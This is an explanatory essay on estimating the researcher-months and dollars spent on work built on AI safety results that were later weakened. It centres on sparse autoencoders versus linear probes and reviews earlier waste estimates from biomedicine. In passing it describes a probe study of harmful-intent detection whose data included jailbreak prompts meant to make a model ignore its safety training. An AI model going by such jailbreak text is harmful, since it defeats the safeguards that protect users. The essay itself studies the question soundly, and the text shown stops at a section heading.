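# Estimating the research effort and money spent building on AI safety results that were later weakened

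## What the estimate measures

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. After one team publishes a finding, other people write papers, run training projects and build software that rely on it. When a later test weakens the finding, some of that work loses value. The estimate counts the time and money spent on all the work that relied on the finding, subtracts what people would have spent anyway and what kept its value, and compares the remainder with the time saved by releasing the finding early.

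One recent chain began in May 2024, when Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had made it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Many other researchers took up the tool. Neel Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on it. In March 2025 the team reported in a post that the tool had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical test. In the same post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in sparse autoencoders, but they did not say by how much.

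### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

At each layer, a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A position in that list rarely stands for a single idea. The likely reason, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

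A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original from the few entries that are left. In the basic design, training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

where z is the original list, ẑ the reconstruction and h the longer list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous active entries, with α setting the balance between the two. The hope is that each active entry, or feature, stands for one concept that a person can recognise. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, and this is much of its appeal. It also makes SAEs hard to check, because there is no list of the model's true concepts to compare them with, a problem that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*,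 set out to get around by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a concept, such as a user asking for something harmful, and labels examples with and without it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on one layer's activations for those examples. The standard classifier is logistic regression, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). A probe takes little compute to train, but it detects only the labeled concept.

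Nanda now considers SAEs good for suggesting explanations when nobody knows what is going on inside a model, but worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds to the evidence against SAEs, reporting that random baselines stay competitive with fully trained SAEs on four measures. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

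### The terms in an invented example

Suppose in January 2024 a team releases a method for detecting deception in language models. In January 2025 a second team shows that a simpler method works better, and by March 2025 most people in the area know this. The first team's finding is now a later-weakened result, meaning a published finding for which later work overturned the main claim, narrowed it, or showed that a simpler method works better.

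The exposure window is the time between the release of a result and the point at which its weakness was widely known. Here it is fourteen months. The window stays open after a critique appears, because people who have not heard of the critique, or do not believe it, keep building on the result. SAEs followed this pattern, according to *Methodological disaster zone* by the Stanford researcher Chris Potts (2026). He dates the period when interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) meant little other than SAEs to roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He had called this convergence on SAEs premature in August 2024. He writes that most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to voice doubts. Potts works on a competing family of methods, so his description of the mood comes from an interested party, but his end date matches the month of the DeepMind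 post.

During the fourteen months, other people produce three papers, a fellowship project and a software library. Only some of this is dependent work, meaning later work whose question, method or conclusion relied on the weakened claim. Paper A extends the method. Paper B uses it in half of its experiments. Paper C mentions it once, in a review of earlier research, and does not rely on it. The estimate measures effort in researcher-months, where one researcher-month is one person's full-time research work for one month. Two engineers who each spend half their time on the library for six months therefore contribute six researcher-months in total.

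| Work | Researcher-months spent | Share that relied on the claim | Researcher-months counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 10 | all | 10 |
| Paper B | 8 | half | 4 |
| Paper C | 9 | none | 0 |
| Fellowship project | 3 | all | 3 |
| Software library | 6 | all | 6 |
| Total | 36 | | 23 |

Gross exposure is everything spent on dependent work, before any subtraction. Here it is 23 researcher-months, or $230,000 at an invented price of $10,000 a month. This overstates the amount wasted. The engineers would have written most of the library anyway, since other methods need the same code for storing activations. If that part of the library took five of their six months, subtracting those months leaves 18 researcher-months.

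The work done in those 18 months also produced some things of value, such as a dataset, a trained fellow, and the knowledge that one approach does not work. Retained value is the share of the dependent work's value that survives the weakening. Suppose it is one third. The same people's best alternative projects would not all have succeeded either, so suppose they would have delivered two thirds of their promised value. The net loss is what remains of gross exposure after subtracting what people would have spent anyway, multiplied by the difference between these two shares. Here that is one third of 18, or 6 researcher-months, which comes to $60,000, about a quarter of the gross figure. The net loss would have been 12 researcher-months with no retained value, and zero with a retained value of two thirds.

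The two figures can also differ widely in real data. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examines 24,008 runs in which AI agents attempted 228 tasks, and finds that 90.2% of the dollar cost went to runs that fell short of the reference score. The paper does not treat this money as wasted, because failed runs rule out approaches. It argues that the waste comes later, when the next agent has no record of the failure and must repeat it. The same reasoning applies to a fellow who spends three months finding that a method does not work. Unless the fellow writes it up, somebody may pay for the same three months of work again.

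### Why AI safety work is hard to count

An estimate based on an index of journal papers would miss much AI safety work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers post preprints (papers released before peer review), write on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and train newcomers through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Speed is one reason they publish this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A forum post may have shaped a dozen projects without receiving a formal citation. Work inside AI companies may never become visible, since some companies have tightened their control over what staff can publish.

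Formal retraction is rare too. In some sciences, a retraction notice gives the estimator a date and an official statement of what went wrong. The largest machine learning conferences generally provide neither, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a conference track for refutations. Nothing can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and voluntary withdrawal is "culturally abnormal" even when authors admit a mistake. One example is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method with nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdote because peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques is scarce.

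Forum posts are easier to correct, but the corrections can be just as hard to detect from citation counts. During a two-week research sprint in the MATS programme, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested whether SAEs make better probes. In the original title of their post, they asked what the technique is good for and answered "Absolutely something!" They have since changed the title and now write in the post that SAE probes do not consistently beat baselines. They made this correction publicly, but there is no retraction to count.

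The greatest difficulty is that later work usually narrows a result without overturning all of it. In a LessWrong thread that zroe1 started about safety papers that fail to replicate, another participant remarked that many papers "only sort of replicate", and that whether this matters depends on what the paper had claimed. Nanda's division has the same consequence for SAEs. A project that used them to generate hypotheses about a puzzling model may have lost very little, while one that relied on them to detect harmful requests probably lost more. Some researchers also dispute how much the SAE results were weakened. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection. An estimator who counts every SAE project as a total loss is taking a side in that dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

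### Whether anyone has published a total

Nobody appears to have published a total, in researcher-months or dollars, for the work built on any single AI safety result that was later weakened. Smith and colleagues give a direction but no figure. Schaeffer and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, lost significant time and resources to an illusion of progress, but they do not give a figure either. Potts gives a figure of $210,000 to $350,000, but it covers only the computing needed to retrain the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large collection that DeepMind released. It excludes salaries and everything that other people built with the collection. The figure also does not represent a loss, because people can still use the collection.

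### Who would use an estimate, and its limits

Funders have the most direct use for an estimate. zroe1 suggested that a small team of early-career people could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year, and a participant in the thread would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did so. Whether this is worth funding depends on how much unchecked results cost. If the typical net loss were $60,000, as in the invented example, the team would have to prevent more than three such losses a year to cover its budget, and it could prevent only the part of each loss that falls after its check. If typical losses run to millions, preventing one would be enough.

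A fellowship mentor faces the same choice on a smaller scale. By the thread's estimate, a junior person needs 10 to 25 hours to check a paper, or roughly 2 to 5% of a three-month project. Mentors have a particular reason to care because, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, flawed papers disproportionately burden early-career researchers, who have less experience in telling sound findings from weak ones.

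Authors have to decide when to release their work. Spending an extra month comparing a method with a simple baseline delays everyone who would have made good use of it, but spares some people a project that was going to fail. Timing matters for negative results too. DeepMind's team released its negative findings as informal notes that it did not consider a good fit for a paper, and such quick release can shorten an exposure window.

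An estimate cannot show who is to blame. Careful researchers can report a finding honestly and still have a better test narrow it a year later, and those who built on it may have acted reasonably on the evidence they had. An estimate also cannot show whether a line of research deserves to continue, because that depends on what further work would achieve. Smith and colleagues themselves found it extremely hard to tell the fundamental problems of SAEs from the fixable ones. Harm outside research, such as at a company that trusted a weak safety method in a product, has to be assessed separately.

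### The steps

1. Fix the claim. Write down what the original publication asserted, what later work left standing, and the dates on which the exposure window opened and closed.
2. Trace the follow-up. Collect the papers, forum posts, fellowship projects, grants and software that used the result.
3. Weight it. Read what each item did with the claim and give it a share between zero and one. For papers, the shares add up to a number of paper-equivalents, one paper-equivalent being the effort of one average paper.
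4. Count months. Turn the weighted items into researcher-months, with part-time staff converted to full-time equivalents (FTE).
5. Price it. Put a dollar figure on the months and add computing and other direct costs, taking care not to count both a grant and the salaries it paid for.
6. Subtract. Remove what people would have spent anyway, then compare the retained value with what the best alternative use would have produced.
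7. Compare. Set the net loss, stated as a range, against the research time that other people gained because the result came out early.

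## What earlier estimates of wasted research counted

Economists and medical researchers have tried several times to estimate the cost of flawed research. Most of their estimates cover only the flawed studies. One set of slides from 2018 also includes the cost of the work that other people built on those studies, which is what gross exposure measures.

### Multiplying a budget by an error rate

The best-known estimate is $28 billion a year, from *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015). The paper multiplied yearly US spending on preclinical research, the laboratory work that comes before trials in people, by the share of that research that other scientists could not reproduce. It attributed 49% of the $114.8 billion in US life sciences spending, or $56.4 billion, to preclinical work and put the irreproducible share at half, which gives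 $28.2 billion.

Most of the uncertainty is in the 50% figure. Freedman and colleagues based it on earlier studies rather than repeating experiments. These studies measured how often errors occur in study design, in biological reagents and reference materials (such as mislabelled cells), in laboratory protocols, and in data analysis and reporting. Freedman and colleagues took a low and a high estimate for each of the four kinds of error. They did not know how often a single study contains several errors, so they calculated two extremes. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the total equals the largest of the four rates, which is 18% using the low estimates. If they overlap as little as possible, the total is the sum of the four rates, which is 88.5% using the high estimates. The midpoint is 53.3%, which they rounded down to 50%.

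The extremes of 18% and 88.5% correspond to about $10 billion and $50 billion a year. The midpoint is only a convention, and Freedman and colleagues accept that the true cost could be much smaller or much larger than $28 billion. They also cite irreproducibility estimates of between 51% and 89% from other studies, which are separate from these extremes. The 89% comes from the drug company Amgen, whose scientists reproduced only 6 of 53 "landmark" studies (Freedman, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2017, *Reproducibility2020*). Landmark studies are not a random sample of preclinical research, so the 89% may not hold for the rest.

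According to Science's *Study claims $28 billion a year spent on irreproducible biomedical research* (2015), problems with reagents and reference materials make up 36% of the errors, study design 28%, data analysis and reporting 25%, and laboratory protocols 11%. These are shares of the errors, so they do not mean that 36% of studies used faulty reagents. The journal that published the estimate issued a *Correction* (2018), which only replaces a wrong web link in the reference list.

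Critics objected mainly to the word "wasted". Ferric Fang, a microbiologist who studies retractions, had not seen the details of the paper when he spoke to Science, but he doubted that anyone could extrapolate from a few earlier studies to half of all preclinical work. He also pointed out that a finding can be correct and still fail to reappear under different conditions. Stefano Bertuzzi, then head of the American Society for Cell Biology, complained in a radio report on GBH (2015) that the analysis lumps fatal flaws, such as contaminated cells, together with poor descriptions of methods, which can stop others from repeating a sound experiment.

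Bertuzzi is right about the definition, since Freedman and colleagues count any error or omission that prevents replication. Freedman agreed on the same programme that the $28 billion is not all wasted effort, and he and his colleagues write in the paper that the money may have brought some return. The $28 billion is therefore a gross figure, because nobody has subtracted the value that the research still had.

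Nobody has subtracted a baseline for an acceptable level of irreproducibility either. Freedman and colleagues write that perfect reproducibility is neither possible nor desirable, because it would make studies much more expensive and sharply reduce their number. They lacked the data on costs and benefits needed to find the best achievable rate. The blogger Chemjobber (2015), in *the costs of irreproducibility*, also argues that the right amount of irreproducible work in the literature is not zero, but agrees that even $5 billion a year is probably too much.

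The $28 billion also leaves out most of the cost to people who relied on the flawed studies. It includes follow-up work only if that work was itself preclinical, American and irreproducible. According to Freedman and colleagues, drug companies usually repeat an academic study before they begin clinical work on it, which takes 3 to 24 months and costs $500,000 to $2 million per study. They do not say how many of these replications companies run, so the total excludes this cost. *Reproducibility2020* lists follow-on research "based on a flawed premise" among the costs to funders.

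A smaller calculation in the 2015 paper comes closer to estimating the cost of a specific error. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, spent about $3.7 billion a year on projects that used cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for experiments. About a quarter of these projects apparently used misidentified or contaminated cells. Buying good cells and testing them every year would cost about $1,000 over an average four-year grant of $450,000, or 0.2% of the award. Freedman and colleagues write that cutting the error rate from a quarter to 10% would improve the use of nearly $750 million, but 15% of $3.7 billion is only $555 million. Even at the lower figure, testing is well worth its cost, because it is cheap and the same error recurs in many projects.

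### Multiplying losses stage by stage

In *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (2009), Chalmers and Glasziou estimated that an even larger share, 85% of all health research, was wasted. In *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* (2016), they admitted that they had found the number hard to believe themselves.

They built their 85% estimate from losses at successive stages. In his slides *Reducing waste in research*, Glasziou writes that about half of studies have avoidable design flaws, half are never published, and half of reports are unusable. Out of 100 studies, then, 50 have a sound design, 25 of those are published, and 12 or 13 of those have a report that a doctor or another researcher can use. The loss is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5%, which the two authors give as 85%.

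The multiplication assumes that badly designed studies are no more likely than good ones to go unpublished or to have poor reports. If half of studies go unpublished and half of the published reports are unusable, these two losses remove 75% of studies. Design flaws could add nothing to this, if they occurred only in studies that were already lost, or they could remove the remaining 25%. The total could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

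The estimate of total waste depends less on any single stage than one might expect. Glasziou and Chalmers (2017) revisited the publication rate in *Can it really be true that 50% of research is unpublished?* and argued that non-publication is a serious waste whatever the exact rate. If 30% of studies went unpublished instead of 50%, the total loss would fall from 87.5% to 82.5%.

The dollar figures vary more, because different publications apply the same rate to different budgets. Glasziou and Chalmers multiplied 85% by $200 billion of yearly global spending to get $170 billion. Glasziou's slides give "over $140 billion". Macleod and colleagues (2014), in *Biomedical research*, estimated that $200 billion of the $240 billion spent on the life sciences in 2010 was wasted, not counting inefficient regulation.

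None of this measures how often results replicate. An unpublished trial counts as a total loss even if its result is correct and could be replicated, and a well-designed, clearly reported study counts as a success even if its finding was a fluke. In a 2017 post for The BMJ, Glasziou and Chalmers argue that unpublished studies and poor reports make it harder to understand why replications differ. The post also lists the choice of research question as a stage before the other three, but the 85% includes no loss from it. Applying the 85% to papers that built on a weakened claim would mostly attribute ordinary failures of design and reporting to that claim.

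### Dividing grants among retracted papers

Fang had already co-authored an estimate that started from individual papers. In *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014) examined 291 papers that journals had retracted for misconduct, nearly all for invented or falsified data. The papers appeared between 1992 and 2012, and all but one came from the United States.

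The team read each paper for the NIH grants that it acknowledged, and looked up how much NIH had paid out under each grant over the whole period. They then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for every paper linked to the same grant, and divided the money equally among them. Their formula was

cost of a paper = sum, over the grants it cites, of (total grant ÷ number of papers linked to that grant)

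after which they adjusted for inflation. Suppose a retracted paper cites a $2 million grant that supported ten papers and a $900,000 grant that supported three. Its cost is $200,000 plus $300,000, or $500,000.

Stern and colleagues could trace NIH money for 149 of the 291 papers. The total came to about $58 million in 2012 dollars. The median cost per paper was $239,381, and a few expensive papers pulled the mean up to $392,582. The most expensive cost $3.6 million, largely because one big grant appeared to have supported no other papers. They suspect that investigations of the research group had reduced its output, leaving fewer papers to share the grant. The formula can therefore make a paper look expensive just because the rest of the project failed.

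To see whether missing grants had biased the result, they recalculated the mean for the 43 papers whose funding they could trace completely. It rose to about $425,000 per paper, which would come to $123.7 million across all 291 papers.

They also calculated a deliberate overestimate by counting the full amount of every grant that had supported any retracted paper. This came to $1.67 billion before adjusting for inflation, about 36 times the $46.9 million they got by dividing each grant equally among its papers. Dividing the money is more reasonable for a grant that supported dozens of sound papers, but the equal shares are an assumption. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories do not necessarily spend the same amount on each paper, and that some research behind a retracted paper may still have helped other studies.

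Stern and colleagues' figures cover only discovered misconduct. They estimate that the cost would be $12.4 billion if only 1% of cases come to light. The figures also exclude investigations, which can cost more than the research. One case at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute cost over $500,000 in legal fees, staff time and other expenses. Most importantly for an estimate of dependent work, Stern and colleagues did not measure the cost of unproductive research by scientists who relied on a retracted paper, which they write "might be even greater" than the cost of the paper itself.

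### Adding follow-up and applications

Brent Goldfarb, a management scholar at the University of Maryland, estimated this missing part in an April 2018 talk to a US National Academies committee studying reproducibility. His slides, *Costs of Reproducibility Crisis* (Goldfarb, 2018), divide the cost of irreproducible research among the original studies, the research that builds on or refutes them, and their practical applications. He took the idea of a growing cost partly from software engineering, where an error costs more to fix the later someone finds it.

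He began with $180 billion of US spending on basic and applied research in 2016 and assumed that half of it was irreproducible. For follow-up, he assumed that people cite only 20% of results "in a meaningful way", which he labelled "a *guess*". For applications, he assumed that between 1% and 20% of research has one, and that each costs 30 times as much as the research behind it.

| Part | Calculation that gives Goldfarb's figure | Goldfarb's figure | With the 50% applied once |
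|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | $180 billion × 50% | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Follow-up | $90 billion × 20% | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Applications, low | $90 billion × 1% × 30 × 50% | $13.5 billion | $27 billion |
| Applications, high | $90 billion × 20% × 30 × 50% | $270 billion | $540 billion |

The $90 billion is already the irreproducible half, so the range for applications halves the money twice. Goldfarb makes the same mistake in his speaker notes, where he starts from $41 billion, which he describes as about half of spending on basic research, and gets $8 billion for follow-up and $6 billion to $120 billion for applications. He can only get that applications range by halving the money a second time. If the 50% is applied once, his assumptions and the slide's $90 billion give $27 billion to $540 billion for applications.

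Goldfarb's follow-up figure has a different problem. He multiplies the cost of the irreproducible studies by his guess at the share that people use, which gives the cost of follow-up only if the follow-up to each of those studies costs exactly as much as the study itself. He does not state this assumption. If each study that people use led to five projects of its own size, the follow-up would cost $90 billion, as much as the irreproducible studies themselves. A full estimate would also multiply by the cost of follow-up relative to the cost of the study it builds on.

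The parts of his estimate also overlap. The same national research budget funds most follow-up studies, so some of the $18 billion is already in the $90 billion. At his 50% rate, half of the follow-up would be irreproducible, so adding the two figures would count about $9 billion twice.

Goldfarb's multiple of 30 apparently comes from a medical case that he describes in detail. In the early 1980s some doctors proposed treating breast cancer with chemotherapy doses high enough to destroy a patient's bone marrow, then replacing the marrow with a transplant. Early support came from papers published in 1984 and 1986 that reinterpreted data from previous studies. Goldfarb calls their conclusions speculative but "not wrong". The director of the National Cancer Institute endorsed the idea, and a critical review in 1988 had little effect.

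Between 1988 and 2001 about 1,000 women took part in clinical trials, at a cost of $60 million. About 35,000 more received the treatment outside trials. At about $50,000 more per patient than standard care, their treatment cost an extra $1.75 billion. The treatment did not improve survival at five years, and about 600 patients died from it. Goldfarb also notes that it became harder to recruit patients for the trials, presumably because they could have the transplant outside a trial without risking being assigned to standard treatment. If so, early enthusiasm for the treatment delayed the finding that it did not improve survival.

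The $1.75 billion cost of treatment is about 29 times the $60 million cost of the trials, close to the 30 in his general estimate. But the trials were themselves follow-up to the original papers, which Goldfarb's slide appears to price at only $50,000. The trials cost 1,200 times that amount, and treatment cost 35,000 times as much. A multiple of the original cost therefore means little unless the estimator says which study counts as the original.

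The $60 million spent on trials would count toward gross exposure because the trials relied on the early claim. But the trials also produced the evidence that the treatment did not work, which the $1.75 billion spent on treatment outside trials did not. Goldfarb asks what would have happened if the treatment had worked, since the early evidence was inconclusive and women were dying of the disease.

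He does not present the case as typical. He writes that most findings never reach practice, that rare events have outsized effects on such totals, and that "we really don't know". This uncertainty affects his application figures most, because a few cases like this one can account for most of the money. His follow-up figure is also uncertain, because he had no count of follow-up projects.

### Applying the methods to one result

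Someone estimating the cost of work built on a single AI safety result can count the projects that used it, so they don't need the 20% figure. That figure would probably have been too low anyway, because people are most likely to ask for an estimate when a result has been widely used, as sparse autoencoders were, and the average result is used less.

The 50% is also unnecessary. It is an estimate of how much research in a whole field is irreproducible, but here the estimator already knows that later work weakened the result. Multiplying the cost of the dependent work by 50% would halve it for no reason, much as Goldfarb's second 50% halved his applications.

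Stern and colleagues' way of dividing grants is easier to apply to AI safety because it works for one paper at a time. However, it needs a full list of what each grant produced, and much of the output in AI safety is forum posts and software. If a $300,000 grant led to three papers and seven substantial posts, an estimator who finds only the papers will assign $100,000 to each, instead of the $30,000 each would get if all ten items shared the grant equally. Equal shares would also be wrong if a paper took much longer than a post, so it is better to divide the money by months of work where those are known.

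The method that Freedman and colleagues used for overlapping errors can help with incomplete lists of follow-up work. Suppose an estimator has counts of 40 dependent projects from a citation search, 25 from a fellowship programme and 15 from a software library, but no project names. The total is between 40, if the largest group contains all the others, and 80, if no project appears twice. With names, the estimator can remove the duplicates and does not need the range.

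Cost figures from medicine do not carry over to AI safety research, whose costs have to be estimated from its own salaries, grants and computing bills. A drug company's replication takes months, compared with the 10 to 25 hours allowed in zroe1's thread for checking a safety paper. Goldfarb cites an estimate of about $100,000 per replication from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes reproducible research. One replication at that price would use up half of the yearly budget that zroe1 proposed for an entire team. The multiple of 30 reflects the price of treating patients, and nothing suggests that it holds for software or for a fellow's three-month project.

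## Fixing the original claim and how far it was weakened

AI safety results usually fail only in part, so the estimator first lists a paper's claims separately, then dates each claim and each challenge to it, and grades how far each claim was weakened. The team that estimated the cost of papers retracted for misconduct did not have to determine which findings had failed, because a retraction covers a whole paper.

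### Four grades

| Grade | Meaning | Dependent work to count |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Later tests have not reduced the claim | None |
| Narrowed | The claim holds in fewer cases than people assumed, and one can say which | Only work that needed the lost cases |
| In doubt | Credible evidence conflicts, or no test has settled the matter | All of it in the high estimate, none in the low one |
| Void | Later work shows that the claim is false as stated | All of it |

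Suppose other people spent 100 researcher-months building on a paper with four claims. Of those, 40 months relied on a claim that still stands, 20 on a void claim, 25 on a claim in doubt, and 15 on a narrowed claim. Only 5 of the last 15 months needed the cases where the narrowed claim fails. Treating the whole paper as wrong counts all 100 months. Grading each claim separately gives a low estimate of 25 months and a high estimate of 50, which includes the work on the claim in doubt. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a month, treating the whole paper as wrong adds at least $500,000 to gross exposure. A project that needed two claims at once gets the worse of their two grades.

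The estimator should date each work by its first public version, because people start building on preprints and posts long before a conference publishes them. The two dates can be a year or more apart.

### What the sparse autoencoder papers claimed

Two of the claims about sparse autoencoders date from autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues made the first in September, in the title of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They also suggested that the method "may" recover "the network's features", meaning the concepts the model itself uses. This claim was stronger, and they raised it only as a possibility, but a project could depend on it as easily as on a result.

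In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had found many interpretable features in a very small, one-layer language model. Anthropic summarised the work as evidence for "better units of analysis than individual neurons". The later dispute over linear probes does not bear on whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons.

The third claim, that SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks, has no clear first publication. Smith and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis to test, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious aims, they should already do some useful task better than other methods. A reasonable start date for the claim is May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude and, by Chris Potts's account, interpretability researchers converged on SAEs.

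### Readable features in random models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually ask a language model to write a short explanation of each feature and then test the explanation. In one common test, a language model is given passages with certain words marked and has to judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the explanation fits the feature.

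Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what can be concluded from such a score. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with the learned weights replaced by random numbers. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which the trained model received random noise instead of words scored close to chance, so the test was working.

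The overlap was smaller in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found that the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Their 2023 check was sound for the model it used, but its result did not hold for larger ones.

Random models probably score well because a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, and a model needs no training to treat the same word consistently. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but it did not grow in random models. The SAEs on trained models had therefore found something extra that the standard score did not measure.

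The claim about readable features still holds, but this result weakens the inference drawn from it that such features must reflect something the model has learned. Projects that offered high scores as proof that they had found a large model's reasoning therefore need other evidence, while projects that used features to sort documents by topic are unaffected.

### DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues tested the practical claim by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They chose this task because they could score it objectively, it mattered to people outside interpretability, and they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick out the important concepts instead, and so keep working on unfamiliar data.

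The probes' training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless requests from another. Some requests included jailbreaks, text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it. The unfamiliar test set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings absent from the training data. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar test set 3,850. The model was a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2.

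The ordinary linear probes, which could use all of the activations at a chosen layer, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

SAE probes that used a single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probes on the unfamiliar set. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

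The team suspected that the SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage because DeepMind had trained them on general text rather than conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data helped but closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data brought no clear further gain. Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, performance on the unfamiliar set fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones.

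SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version had questions only among the harmless examples, so a probe could succeed by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues noticed this because a question-mark feature was one of the best at separating the two groups. They then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probes they were comparing with SAEs. They acknowledge that this tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs, but think they could have found the problem by simpler means.

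The team changed direction because other teams had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and because the successes they knew of were mostly in niche settings. Their probing results alone would not have been enough. They paused research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, and they did not claim that their findings applied to all unfamiliar data. They had also become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should be expected to outperform the alternatives. Harmful intent may depend on the judgement of whoever labels the data, in which case no small set of the model's own concepts would match it.

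Kantamneni and colleagues provide broader evidence from 113 detection tasks. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets. If those wins were predictable, a system using both kinds should have outperformed ordinary probes alone, but the team could not build one that did so consistently. Nobody can yet say in advance where an SAE will help, which is a good reason to grade the detection claim void rather than narrowed. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that early results in favour of SAEs repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough baseline.

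### What the replies change

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested a different claim from the one people were drawing conclusions about. Neel Nanda had written that the team's work tested original hopes for SAEs, including that they would represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose a model completely. Marks replied that even if an SAE decomposed a model perfectly, its sparse probes might do no better on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs.

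Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. He could not say which, and this supports Marks's point about what the experiment can establish. An estimator should therefore not use the probing result to judge the claim about true concepts.

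Other evidence does bear on that claim. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a January 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If two runs produce different lists of features, at most one can be the model's true list. Marks himself accepts that SAEs are more like methods for grouping similar data than a way to discover a model's true representations, and that people who had counted on an exhaustive account should change their minds. Smith and colleagues doubt that a true list exists. Without such a list to test against, the claim is best graded as in doubt.

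Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic defence of SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They accept the negative results but argue that their scope is limited. They make much the same distinction as Nanda, between acting on a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, and discovering an unknown one, such as which features of a headline attract readers.

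They argue that SAEs should do badly with known concepts because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe trained on the originals has more to work with. In discovery, a researcher can check each suggestion afterwards, so an unreliable feature wastes only a little time, whereas in a detector it causes errors. For example, a researcher who uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers can test it by labeling the headlines directly.

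Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two positive results. In one, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses about text than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly. In the other, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to show that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. The first result comes from the five people who wrote the position paper, so it needs independent confirmation.

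The division is also less clear than they suggest. Finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset is a discovery task, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at it. This matters more for choosing a tool today than for estimating exposure, because a project that used SAEs to find unexpected patterns needed them to work but did not usually need them to be the only method that worked.

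Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also succeed with known concepts. The title of the June 2025 version of their paper ended "not to act on known concepts", but in the ICML version they dropped those words and mentioned increasingly positive results. One of these results concerns steering, where the evidence now conflicts, so the steering claim is graded separately from the detection claim.

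### A smaller case

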